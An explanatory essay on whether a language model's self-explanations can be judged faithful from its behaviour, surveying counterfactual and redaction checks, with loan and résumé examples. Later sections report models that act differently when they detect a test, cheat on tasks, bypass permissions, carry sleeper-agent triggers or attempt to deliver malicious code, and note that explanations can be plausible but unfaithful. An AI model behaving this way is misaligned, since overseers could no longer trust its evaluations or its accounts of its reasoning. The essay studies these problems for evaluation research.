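# Can a language model's explanation of itself be judged faithful from its behaviour?

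## What self-explanations are and what it means to call one faithful

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. A user can ask a model why it gave a particular answer. The reply is a self-explanation, a model's account in words of why it produced its own output. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, chose the term because the system that makes the decision also supplies the justification. In earlier research, a separate program usually did the explaining.

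A self-explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what produced the model's output. Researchers roughly agree on this definition, but they disagree about what to check an explanation against, because a model contains billions of numbers and nobody can find the cause of an answer just by looking at them.

Self-explanations come in two forms, which differ in when the model writes them. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then gives its answer. In a post-hoc explanation the answer comes first, and the model accounts for it afterwards. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as pairs of random draws, where *x* is the input, *y* the answer, *r* the reasoning and *z* the later explanation:

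- Chain of thought: *r* ~ p(*r* | *x*), then *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*, *r*)
- Post-hoc explanation: *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *y*)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and the bar means "given". In the first line the model draws its answer from probabilities that can depend on the reasoning it has just written, so the reasoning may be part of what caused the answer. But as Sun notes, a coherent chain of thought can still rationalise an answer that other factors determined. In the second line the answer already exists when the model writes the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused it and can only describe what came earlier.

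### Plausible and faithful

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £8,000 on credit cards, has worked for the same employer for two years, and lives in a postcode where many earlier borrowers failed to repay. The model refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, it answers, "because income is low."

Most people would accept that explanation, because lenders care about income and £30,000 is a modest one. It would sound just as reasonable if it were false, for example if the postcode had tipped the decision and the model would have refused a much richer applicant from the same street.

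Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for conflating plausibility with faithfulness. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". They give the example of a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with the reasons the program gives. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge will take it for the real basis of the forecast.

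An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more often and make better decisions. The highlights would still have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

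Language models are unusually good at producing plausible explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes this to the range of human writing in the training data, and to a later stage of training in which human ratings steer the model towards answers that people like. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that models tend to agree with and flatter their users. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that plausible explanations may not be fully faithful. The researchers asked models of widely different sizes to explain answers the models had just given on three classification tasks. The explanations largely matched human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process as the researchers measured it.

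The distinction has legal weight in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes an official commentary on the notices that lenders must send to people they turn down. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons in a notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If a lender's scoring system marked someone down for the age of their car, the lender has to give that reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The rule therefore requires the faithful reason even when a more plausible one is available. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) also interpret the rule as requiring faithfulness. They report that the duty still stands, although in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its earlier guidance on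 how it applies to complex algorithms.

### Behaviour, inner workings and the counterfactual input

Two kinds of fact about the bank's model might make "because income is low" true or false. The first concerns its behaviour, which is what it outputs on given inputs, including how often it gives each output. An example is that it refuses this applicant at £30,000. The second concerns its inner workings, which are the computations that turn an input into an output, such as how the network processes the digits of that figure to produce a refusal. These computations involve weights (numbers fixed by training), activations (numbers computed anew for each input) and circuits (groups of components that together carry out some step).

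Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made much the same distinction before language models could explain themselves. They observed that explaining an algorithm usually meant trying to convey its internal state or logic. They proposed instead telling people how the decision depended on facts outside the algorithm. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have approved one at £45,000.

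The second half of that sentence describes a counterfactual input, an altered version of an input that is run to see whether the output changes. For the invented applicant, a tester would change the income from £30,000 to £45,000, leave the debt, job and postcode as they are, and resubmit the application. If the model now approves the loan, the refusal did depend on income, as the explanation implied. If it refuses again, that is some evidence against the explanation, but £45,000 may still count as low, so a careful tester would also try £60,000.

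Other changes test what the explanation left out. If we put the income back to £30,000 and change the postcode, and the model approves this version too, then the postcode also made a difference and the explanation didn't mention it. A language model can give different outputs on the same input, so one approval after one refusal might be chance. Refusals in 95 of 100 runs at the lower income and in 10 of 100 at the higher one would be much harder to attribute to chance.

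Madsen and colleagues call this sort of rerun a self-consistency check. The tester runs the model again on an altered input to see whether it does what its explanation implies. In their example, a model rejects a job candidate with a biology degree for a senior software post. The user then asks for the smallest edit to the résumé that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaces the degree with one in computer science. The edited résumé goes into a fresh session, and the model answers yes. The fresh session matters because in the old one, the user's request for a yes might be the only reason the model agrees.

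Explanations can fail such a check. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle kills four men if it keeps straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to keep straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle doesn't allow for that, so a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

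### Three assumptions beneath the tests

The usual starting point is Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) adopt it explicitly in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. But Jacovi and Goldberg also asked what a model's reasoning process is supposed to be, and how anyone could compare two of them. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and restated it as an accurate attribution of causality to the model. Shanklin and colleagues instead define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's *behaviour* for a particular input. Much of the later disagreement depends on whether "reasoning process" and "behaviour" amount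 to the same thing.

Researchers had no standard definition of faithfulness, so they built tests for whatever properties they thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed these tests and identified three assumptions that they relied on.

The **model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If two banks' models agree on every possible application, then by this assumption they also reason alike, so a method that explains one model's refusals by income and the other's by debt must be unfaithful. The assumption also supports a second test, for explanations that amount to a decision rule. Such an explanation is unfaithful if applying the rule gives different decisions from the model's. When a computer can't run the explanation as a rule, people can read the input and the explanation and try to say what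 the model decided.

The "only if" half is bolder because it rules out two models that always agree yet work differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even the "if" half is shaky for language models, since the same model can give different outputs on two runs. A defender could reply that we should compare how often each output occurs, which rescues the assumption but requires many more runs.

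The **prediction assumption** is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If the bank's model refuses one applicant on £30,000 and another on £30,200 whose forms otherwise match, it should not give income as the reason for the first refusal and a short employment record as the reason for the second. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumption is better for showing that an explanation is unfaithful than for showing that it is faithful. One inconsistent pair is enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require checking a huge number of pairs, perhaps every possible input.

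The assumption is hard to apply because a tester cannot tell by eye which inputs are similar for the model. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, removing a comma can change a language model's output. That does not quite refute the assumption, since removing the comma may really have changed the reasoning.

The **linearity assumption** holds that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that the parts contribute independently. Explanations that score or highlight words rely on this assumption, as do the erasure tests researchers use to check them. Say the bank's model refuses the applicant with probability 0.9. A tester deletes the income line and the probability drops to 0.3, which suggests that the refusal depended heavily on that line. If the tester instead deletes everything except the income line and the probability stays near 0.9, income was enough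 on its own. Researchers call the first property comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency.

Independence is a strong assumption. Imagine a model that refuses only people who combine a low income with large debts. Income makes no difference for someone without debts, so a single score for its importance would be wrong either for people with large debts or for people without any. Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumption because parts of the literature rely on it, but say in a footnote that they do not necessarily endorse it. Another difficulty is that a language model may keep labelling a text as positive or negative after testers have removed every word that carried sentiment, as in cases cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues.

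### Why nobody can simply check

All three assumptions connect the hidden reasoning to something a tester can record. Two further claims by Jacovi and Goldberg explain why this indirect approach is needed.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An experienced loan officer who reads "because income is low" can say whether a sensible lender would refuse for that reason, but this only judges whether the explanation is plausible. Reference explanations written by people have the same defect, because they record what the model ought to have considered. Suppose the model turned down a good applicant because of a typing error in the postcode. The faithful explanation would mention the error, but no loan officer would list it as a good reason to refuse.

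The other claim is that supervision for faithfulness cannot be obtained. Supervision means training a model on examples labelled with the right answer. People can label photographs of cats because they can see the cats. To teach the bank's model to explain itself faithfully, someone would need a set of its refusals, each labelled with the true reason. Jacovi and Goldberg say only that this is out of reach "for similar reasons". Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, add that even good labels would not stay correct. A detail that influences one model may not influence another, and further training can change what influences the same model, so faithfulness has "no static ground truth".

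The argument against human judgement applies more strongly to opinions about an explanation than to experiments. The loan officer cannot tell by reading the explanation whether income drove the refusal, but she can change the income figure and resubmit the form without understanding the model. Jacovi and Goldberg did not object to tests, but wanted them to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no. However, the officer's rerun only gives her another output. To treat it as evidence about the model's reasoning, she needs an assumption that links the two, and each of the three available assumptions is open to doubt. This leaves open whether the model's behaviour can be used to judge its explanation if nobody can inspect the true process.

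## The case for judging faithfulness by behaviour

Several research groups base their tests of self-explanations on reruns like the loan officer's. Their papers contain different parts of the reasoning, which fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. A self-explanation is a claim about what an output depended on.
2. Such a claim implies something about what the model would do on other inputs.
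3. A tester can check what it implies by running the model on those inputs.
4. Outsiders cannot see the inner workings of closed models, and even experts struggle to read those of open models.

The conclusion is that behaviour must be the test of whether a self-explanation is faithful.

### The four premises

The first premise fits explanations such as "because income is low", which most people would take to mean that the refusal depended on the applicant's income. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the premise true by definition. It uses "explanation" only for claims about behaviour that experiments can test. This definition excludes accounts of the model's internal computation or its training data.

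Some explanations seem to be about a model's beliefs instead. Anthropic publishes reports on its new Claude models, called system cards, and recent ones contain conclusions such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that this is reassuring only because it suggests the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not held that view. A claim about belief can therefore contain a claim about dependence. But they think detecting such states can also be valuable in itself, so the premise leaves out some of what people want from an explanation.

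The second premise lets a tester turn an explanation into an experiment. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, if a model misdescribes some code because the parameter names misled it, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. Everyday explanations are often less definite. "Because income is low" implies that a high enough income would have changed the decision, but not how high. If an explanation is vague enough, no rerun can contradict it. Madsen and colleagues therefore test only kinds of explanation whose implications they can state exactly. They add that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations that such tests cannot check.

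As for the third premise, a tester only needs to send the model some text and read the reply. Anyone who can do that can also find out what the model does without asking it why, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that predicting a result is no use in itself to such a person. They value the tests as a stand-in for harder cases that no rerun can settle, because a method that does well where we can check it deserves more trust where we can't. An explanation can also save work by suggesting which of the many possible changes to a form is worth trying.

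The fourth premise starts from the fact that many companies offer access to their models only through an interface that returns outputs. Madsen and colleagues designed their tests for this situation. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but they may not be able to interpret them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that looked convincing until other researchers examined them. One method used a network's attention scores, which set how much each internal representation contributes to a later step, to measure how much each word mattered. But by that stage the network may already have combined information from different words, so a score may not belong to the word it seems to belong to. Researchers used another method, probing, to look for grammatical knowledge inside models, but it could find just as much in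 untrained networks.

Newer tools have not solved the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues tried three and found that none helped another AI system predict what a model would do. These failures show that a model's inner workings are hard to read, not that they offer no evidence, so the failures are a better reason to prefer behavioural tests than to use only those tests.

### Three checks on a résumé

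Madsen and colleagues devised self-consistency checks for three forms of explanation. They illustrate the checks with the screening of job applications. According to them, Amazon found in 2018 that being in a women's chess club counted against candidates, while being in a chess club counted in their favour.

A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the input that should produce the opposite answer. The edit that changed the biology degree to a computer science degree was one example. The tester had allowed the model, Meta's Llama 2, to change at most five words, and the explanation passed because the model answered yes to the edited version in a new session. If an edit from "Women's chess club" to "Chess club" passed the same test, it would expose a bias against women.

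A feature-attribution explanation is a list of the words that mattered most. The tester asks the model which words are needed to answer the question, and for a résumé it might list "Women" and "BSc degree". A program replaces each listed word with "REDACTED". The tester then asks the original question about the redacted résumé in a new session. The model is allowed to answer "unknown" in either session, and the explanation passes if it does so in the second.

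For a redaction explanation, the model blanks out the important words itself and returns something like "REDACTED chess club". The rest of the check is the same. Madsen and colleagues thought redaction might be easier for models because they are probably good at copying text.

Madsen and colleagues let the model answer "unknown" so that they didn't have to rely on its stated confidence. Other researchers had found that ChatGPT's numerical confidence ratings were poorly calibrated, and that it tended not to choose an answer when information was missing. The "unknown" option made use of that tendency. Madsen and colleagues blanked words out instead of deleting them because deletion can leave ungrammatical text, and a model might react to the grammar instead of the missing information.

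The two blanking tests can be harder to pass than the counterfactual one. Suppose the biology degree was the reason for the rejection. With the degree blanked out, the model might still answer no because the candidate has little work experience, and the list would fail even though it named the deciding fact. To pass, a list has to include everything the model could base an answer on.

The résumé was only an illustration, and the experiments used other tasks. The models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, answer two sets of multiple-choice questions about short texts, and decide whether one passage followed from another. They were open chat models from 2023: two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. None of them gave faithful explanations on every task and with every type of explanation. The larger Llama 2 did well with counterfactuals only on the film reviews,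 and with lists of words only on the pairs of passages and one of the multiple-choice sets. On the film reviews, the most faithful type of explanation was the counterfactual for Llama 2, the list of words for Mistral and the redaction for the larger Falcon. The researchers tried rewording the prompts only on the larger Llama 2, and it made little difference. They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

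The researchers kept only the items that each model had answered correctly. If a model had mistaken a positive review for a negative one, a counterfactual could have seemed to succeed without changing anything. The results therefore don't cover explanations of mistakes, which are often the ones people most want.

Those models are now very old. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran the counterfactual check on ten models from the later Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, again using film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling of model size, the share of explanations that passed rose by 12 percentage points. A low pass rate may therefore partly reflect a model's limited ability to understand and edit text.

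### What a pass or a failure is worth

Madsen and colleagues consider a failed check less informative than a passed one, because after a failure we don't know whether the model is unable to give faithful explanations of that kind or whether another prompt or a second try would have produced one. This is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that inconsistent decisions could disprove faithfulness much more easily than consistent ones could prove it, since a failed check still counts against the particular explanation that failed, even if it is weak evidence about what the model can do. Ordinary users won't experiment with prompts, however, so Madsen and colleagues tried several wordings and regarded even one that led to unfaithful explanations as a serious problem.

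Passing a test confirms only one implication of an explanation, and that implication may be trivial. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could redact an entire text, and the explanation would pass because nobody could classify what was left. They accept that it would count as faithful, but it would be of little use to a reader. They did not see any model redact a whole text.

Something close to this did happen with counterfactuals. One film review in the paper's appendix complains that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly is awful, seems to take place in America and gives him an Irish accent. The tester asked Llama 2 to make the review positive with as few edits as possible. Llama 2 returned an almost completely new review, praising the film as thrilling and a "must-see". In a new session the model labelled this review positive, so the explanation passed, but that result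 shows only that the model recognises a glowing review.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how common such oversized edits are in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked seven models to predict people's incomes, house prices and whether patients had heart disease from descriptions with two to four features. They ran each model on every combination of feature values to find exactly where its answer changed, so they could compare its edit with the smallest one that would have worked.

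OpenAI's o3 passed the ordinary check every time, but its edits were much larger than necessary. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with four floors, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet. This is a bit like telling our loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if they earned £500,000.

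When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly changed too little. On the income task, the average pass rate fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable answers do not seem to be the reason, because when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed edits failed with every wording. Mayne and colleagues trace the requirement that a counterfactual should change as little as possible to the philosopher David Lewis's work in 1973 and to Wachter and colleagues.

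Kalyvas and colleagues report that the edits in their study stayed close to the original texts, which seems to contradict this. But they measured how much of the wording and meaning the edits preserved, and did not look for the smallest edit that would have worked. Changing £30,000 to £300,000 on a loan form keeps nearly all of the wording but is still a far larger change than needed.

They also tried asking models to identify the key evidence first and then change only that. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. The prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, which would have looked like an improvement without the reruns.

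### The model as witness and judge

In all three of Madsen and colleagues' checks, the same model gives the answer, explains it and then produces the output that determines whether the explanation passes, which looks circular.

The tester gives the model a résumé and the original question in a new session, with no sign that anyone has written an explanation. The model's reply is therefore an example of the behaviour that the explanation was about. The objection would succeed if the tester asked the model whether its explanation was true. A person's claim that coffee keeps them awake is testimony, but if we give them coffee in the evening and they lie awake until three, we have observed their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiments, which an AI system designs. The results come from rerunning the model under study, so they remain valid even if the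 system that chose the experiments has poor judgement.

The objection is stronger against the choice of test. In the counterfactual check, the model writes the altered input and can pick an easy one, as with Ned Kelly and the enormous house. Someone else could choose the altered inputs instead, as Mayne and colleagues do in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by taking similar cases from real datasets.

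A model can also pass without any self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanations will pass if it imitates people well enough both when it labels texts and when it edits them. They ran the first answer, the explanation and the check in separate sessions. In their standard prompt for explaining film review labels, they asked the model to edit the review so that the sentiment was positive. The prompt did not mention the model or its earlier answer, so any competent writer could have done the task. Asking instead for a review that "you" would classify as positive made little difference. A pass therefore shows that the explanation was right about the model's behaviour, but not that the model arrived at it by examining itself. Those who judge faithfulness by behaviour can accept this, because they require only that the explanation be accurate, however it was produced.

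More worryingly, a model might detect that it is being tested and behave consistently only then. Mayne and colleagues saw signs that models had detected the evaluation. They describe this as rare so far, but warn that it could distort future tests.

### Why the rerun needs a fresh session

A new session keeps the model from seeing what the tester wants. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured the effect of this. They asked seven open models to edit inputs so that the models' answers would change to a given target, then ran each edited input both on its own and with the earlier conversation in context. The table shows how often the models gave the target answer.

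| Task | Model | New session | Earlier conversation in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census descriptions | Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 99% |
| School mathematics problems | Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |
| Hypothetical decisions about people, such as loans | Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% |

In the first two rows, a tester who stayed in the same conversation would have greatly overestimated how faithful the explanations were. In the last row, the tester would have underestimated it. So the earlier conversation doesn't simply make the model more obliging, and a tester could not correct for its influence by subtracting a fixed amount.

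The new session is only for the check. In 12 of 20 comparisons, Kalyvas and colleagues found that pass rates were highest when the model wrote its explanation in the same conversation as its original answer.

If earlier text can change later answers, giving an explanation can make the model behave as the explanation describes. Imagine that the bank's model refused our applicant because of the postcode but gave low income as the reason. The applicant replies, "What if I earned £45,000?" The model may now approve the loan because that fits what it has just written. If so, its explanation will be a good guide to its behaviour for the rest of the conversation, even though it was wrong about the refusal. A new session would expose the error, since the model would still refuse the applicant at £45,000 because of the postcode. But it wouldn't show how the model will behave in the current conversation.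 To test that, someone would have to leave the explanation in place and run the model again.

Asking for an explanation may also affect the original decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that models' accuracy changes when they have to explain their predictions. If the bank's prompt asks for a decision and its reasons, a rerun that asks only for the decision may test a slightly different process. The safest rerun keeps everything in the prompt that could have influenced the original answer, except the detail being tested, and leaves out everything that came after that answer.

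Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) note in *Introspective Coupling* that training a model to explain its answers can change those answers. They therefore count an explanation as faithful only if it fits the model's current behaviour, rather than its behaviour before the training.

### Evidence, definition or usefulness

Someone who accepts all four premises could still mean three different things by saying that behaviour must be the test. They could mean that behaviour is the only evidence we have about whether an explanation is faithful, that faithfulness consists only in fitting the model's behaviour, or that behaviour is what users need to know about, whatever happens inside the model.

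The premises lead most directly to the claim about evidence, which the researchers' own reasons also support best. Karvonen and colleagues use reruns because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, and Madsen and colleagues do so because models are too complex for people to analyse by hand. Mayne and colleagues likewise note that researchers cannot observe the true explanation in practice. Kalyvas and colleagues, the most cautious, call counterfactuals written by a model useful behavioural evidence but warn against treating them as direct access to its internal reasoning.

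Behaviour is better described as the most widely available evidence of faithfulness than as the only evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reviews several established measures of faithfulness and finds that they all work at the level of text and behaviour, but it also mentions work that examines activations. Guo and colleagues score explanations by rerunning the model, and also examine its activations.

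Hardly anyone claims outright that being faithful just means fitting the model's behaviour, though some passages come close. Madsen and colleagues write of explanations that would be "self-consistent and thus faithful", and they count any counterfactual that passes their check as faithful. But they also describe faithfulness as reflecting the model's reasoning process, and they introduced their checks because the truth about that process is inaccessible. Behaviour is accessible, so they must mean a truth about something else. Similarly, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, also by Madsen and colleagues, glosses "faithful" in the abstract as "true to the model's behavior", but in the introduction it requires a faithful explanation to reflect the model's logic.

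Mayne and colleagues hold that people who read a faithful explanation should get better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. Better prediction is therefore a sign of faithfulness, but they write that it does not by itself confirm that an explanation contains the model's true criteria for its decisions.

Guo and colleagues go further in practice, judging an explanation faithful if it identifies the parts of the input that influence the model's decision. They call labels built entirely from reruns "ground-truth explanations". But they present this as a view adopted for their study, and in a footnote they avoid claiming that models have complete access to their internal computations. Karvonen and colleagues restrict the word "explanation" to claims about behaviour, which reruns can test directly, but they don't say that every faithful explanation has to be such a claim. The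 closest match in wording is Shanklin and colleagues' definition of faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour for a particular input.

Defending the claim properly requires another premise. One candidate is the bolder half of the model assumption, that two models that always agree must also reason alike. If this is true, a model's behaviour on all possible inputs determines how it reasons, so an explanation that fits all of that behaviour can't misdescribe the reasoning. If it is false, two banks' models could reason differently and still refuse exactly the same applicants. A correct explanation of one model's reasoning would then fit the other model's behaviour equally well, but be wrong about how that model reached its decisions.

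The claim about usefulness does not depend on resolving this dispute. Mayne and colleagues say that explanations are useful mainly because they show users how a model behaves on inputs similar to their own. In their earlier study of oversized edits, they imagine a doctor asking what would have to change for a model to rate a patient's risk of heart disease as low instead of high. The model replies that a systolic blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would be enough. If the model does behave that way, the doctor and patient have learned something they can use without knowing how the network arrived at its rating, and much the same is true of the refused loan applicant.

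Other people, such as those investigating whether a model deliberately concealed its misbehaviour, also need to know what led the model to act as it did. They may not be able to find out by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to design an altered input that isolates the suspected cause.

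## The case that faithfulness concerns the model's inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank hold that every existing test of self-explanations, including one they designed, measures only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. They therefore deny that reruns measure faithfulness.

The test designers define faithfulness as accuracy about a model's true reasoning process, yet none of the tests examines how the network turned the input into an answer. A model that passes has explained itself consistently, which may convince people that it is faithful, but the testers have learned nothing about the weights and circuits that produced the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore want researchers to stop calling such results measurements of faithfulness.

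### Separate processes for answering and explaining

Parcalabescu and Frank describe self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A network that has learned to imitate both people's answers and people's explanations may produce the two in different ways. In the bank's model, one group of components might refuse applicants from certain postcodes, while another reproduces the way lenders usually talk about refusals. If people in those postcodes tend to earn less, "because income is low" will fit most of the refusals. Parcalabescu and Frank note that the two processes might not even share parameters (weights), and that shared parameters could also produce outputs that contradict each other.

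Still, an explanation can be true even if it comes from a separate process, just as a radio commentator can describe a football match accurately without playing in it. The definition requires only that the explanation describe the decision accurately. The argument from separate processes is better used as a reason for caution about the evidence. If nothing connects the explanation to the decision, their agreement so far may be a coincidence, and there is less reason to expect it to last.

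A researcher who could read the whole network would still need a standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank do not offer one, and they concede that it is unclear how far the parameters behind an answer may differ from those behind its explanation before the explanation stops being faithful. Some difference is unavoidable, since writing a sentence about income requires different computation from choosing between "approve" and "refuse".

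The claim that consistency is necessary also needs qualifying, because a failed check counts against an explanation only if the tester has correctly worked out what the explanation implies. A model might check income first and refuse anyone earning under £35,000 without reading further. If the income is high enough, it checks debts and refuses anyone who owes more than £5,000. It refuses our applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000, and correctly explains that the income was too low. A tester then raises the income to £45,000, and the model refuses again because of the debts. The explanation seems to have failed, although it accurately described the first refusal. The tester would have to clear the debts as well to see that income matters. Parcalabescu and Frank mention a related weakness in a test that inserts words into the input, because the insertion may shift the model's focus to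 another part of the text.

### Two models that agree on the bank's records

In an appendix, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that any judgement that a single explanation is faithful can only be temporary. The model may have been consistent so far only because nobody has found the edit that would reveal an inconsistency. They compare the tester to a policeman who spends hours questioning a suspect. A test of the model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector, which picks up signs such as blood pressure and sweating that the suspect cannot easily suppress. But blood pressure rises for many reasons and somebody has to interpret it, which suggests that measurements of a model's inner workings would be open to interpretation too.

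Suppose the bank tries out two models on 10,000 past applications. The income model refuses everyone who earns under £35,000, and the postcode model refuses everyone who lives in certain postcodes. In the bank's records, the people who earn under £35,000 happen to be exactly the people who live in those postcodes, so the two models make the same 10,000 decisions. Both explain their refusals with "because income is low". Only the income model's explanation is true, but the bank cannot tell that from its records.

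But the tester can make up an applicant who is not in the records, one who earns £60,000 and lives in one of the listed postcodes. The income model approves the loan and the postcode model refuses it. The pair therefore shows only that she needed to test more, and gives no reason to think that faithfulness cannot be judged from behaviour.

A parallel problem arises when scientists use a model to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask whether a model that predicts a phenomenon well also works the way the phenomenon does, a separate question from whether a model describes itself correctly. They imagine two models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays, one by signs of disease and the other by how the patient was positioned. If positioning goes with the diagnosis in every group of patients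 that doctors can test, researchers will never tell the models apart by collecting data from more patients. They would have to create a case that separates them, perhaps by editing an image to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position. Someone testing the bank's model can create such a case more easily, because she can type in any application she likes, but she must first suspect that the model uses the postcode.

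Random testing can miss rare cases where the explanation fails. If the tester draws 1,000 applications at random and the explanation fits the model's decision every time, she can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of applications drawn in the same way. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. It doesn't show whether the explanation holds for kinds of application that she never draws. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, a million random applications may not contain it. A sleeper agent is still an extreme version of the postcode model, because its behaviour changes on some input.

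Parcalabescu and Frank also recall a case from their own field, where researchers train systems to judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise. Researchers took time to notice that such a system could often answer correctly without seeing the premise, because the dataset was biased. They needed only a behavioural test to discover this, which was to leave the premise out. Parcalabescu and Frank complain about the delay, and people who need to know whether a live chatbot has just explained itself faithfully usually cannot wait that long.

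### When a model recognises the test

More tests may not help if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, as Mayne and colleagues warn. For example, if an auditor's invented applications looked tidier than real ones, the bank's model could decide the invented ones by income and the real ones by postcode. Its explanation that it decides by income would then be true only during the audit.

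Some recent models respond to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous forum writer peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an extra line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The writer calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single line in a single task.

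The UK AI Security Institute met the same problem on a larger scale. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The researchers could not tell whether newer Claude models had improved or were just better at recognising when their behaviour was being tested.

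The bank could respond by hiding altered applications among real ones. If the model cannot tell them apart, it cannot behave well only on the tests. Recognition therefore makes behavioural evidence harder to collect, but the tester still lacks only a fact about behaviour, which is how the model acts when it does not recognise a test.

### Two models that agree on every possible application

A different pair of models poses a harder problem. The subtraction model takes twice the applicant's debts away from their income and refuses if the result is below £20,000. Our applicant earns £30,000 and owes £8,000, so the model subtracts £16,000, gets £14,000 and refuses. The table model does no subtraction. It stores a debt limit for every income the form accepts and refuses anyone who owes more. The limit for an income of £30,000 is £5,000, so it refuses our applicant too.

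The limits in the table are exactly those that the subtraction rule would give, so the two models make the same decision on every possible application. Suppose they also respond identically to every other text, including the question of why they refused an application. Both answer, "I took twice your debts from your income, and the result was under £20,000." This is true of the subtraction model and false of the table model. Any rerun will give the same result for both, so a behavioural test must judge the two explanations alike and will be wrong about one of them.

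This pair contradicts the stronger half of the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, which is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Oh and Jin end their argument with a similar pair, two models that match a phenomenon on every input though only one is organised like the phenomenon. They think such differences are ordinary, since many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

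Whether this matters for a self-explanation depends on its content. "Because income is low" implies that the decision depended on income, without specifying whether the model used subtraction or a table. That dependence is a property of the function a model computes, however the model computes it. So if changing the income changes the subtraction model's decision, it must also change the table model's decision.

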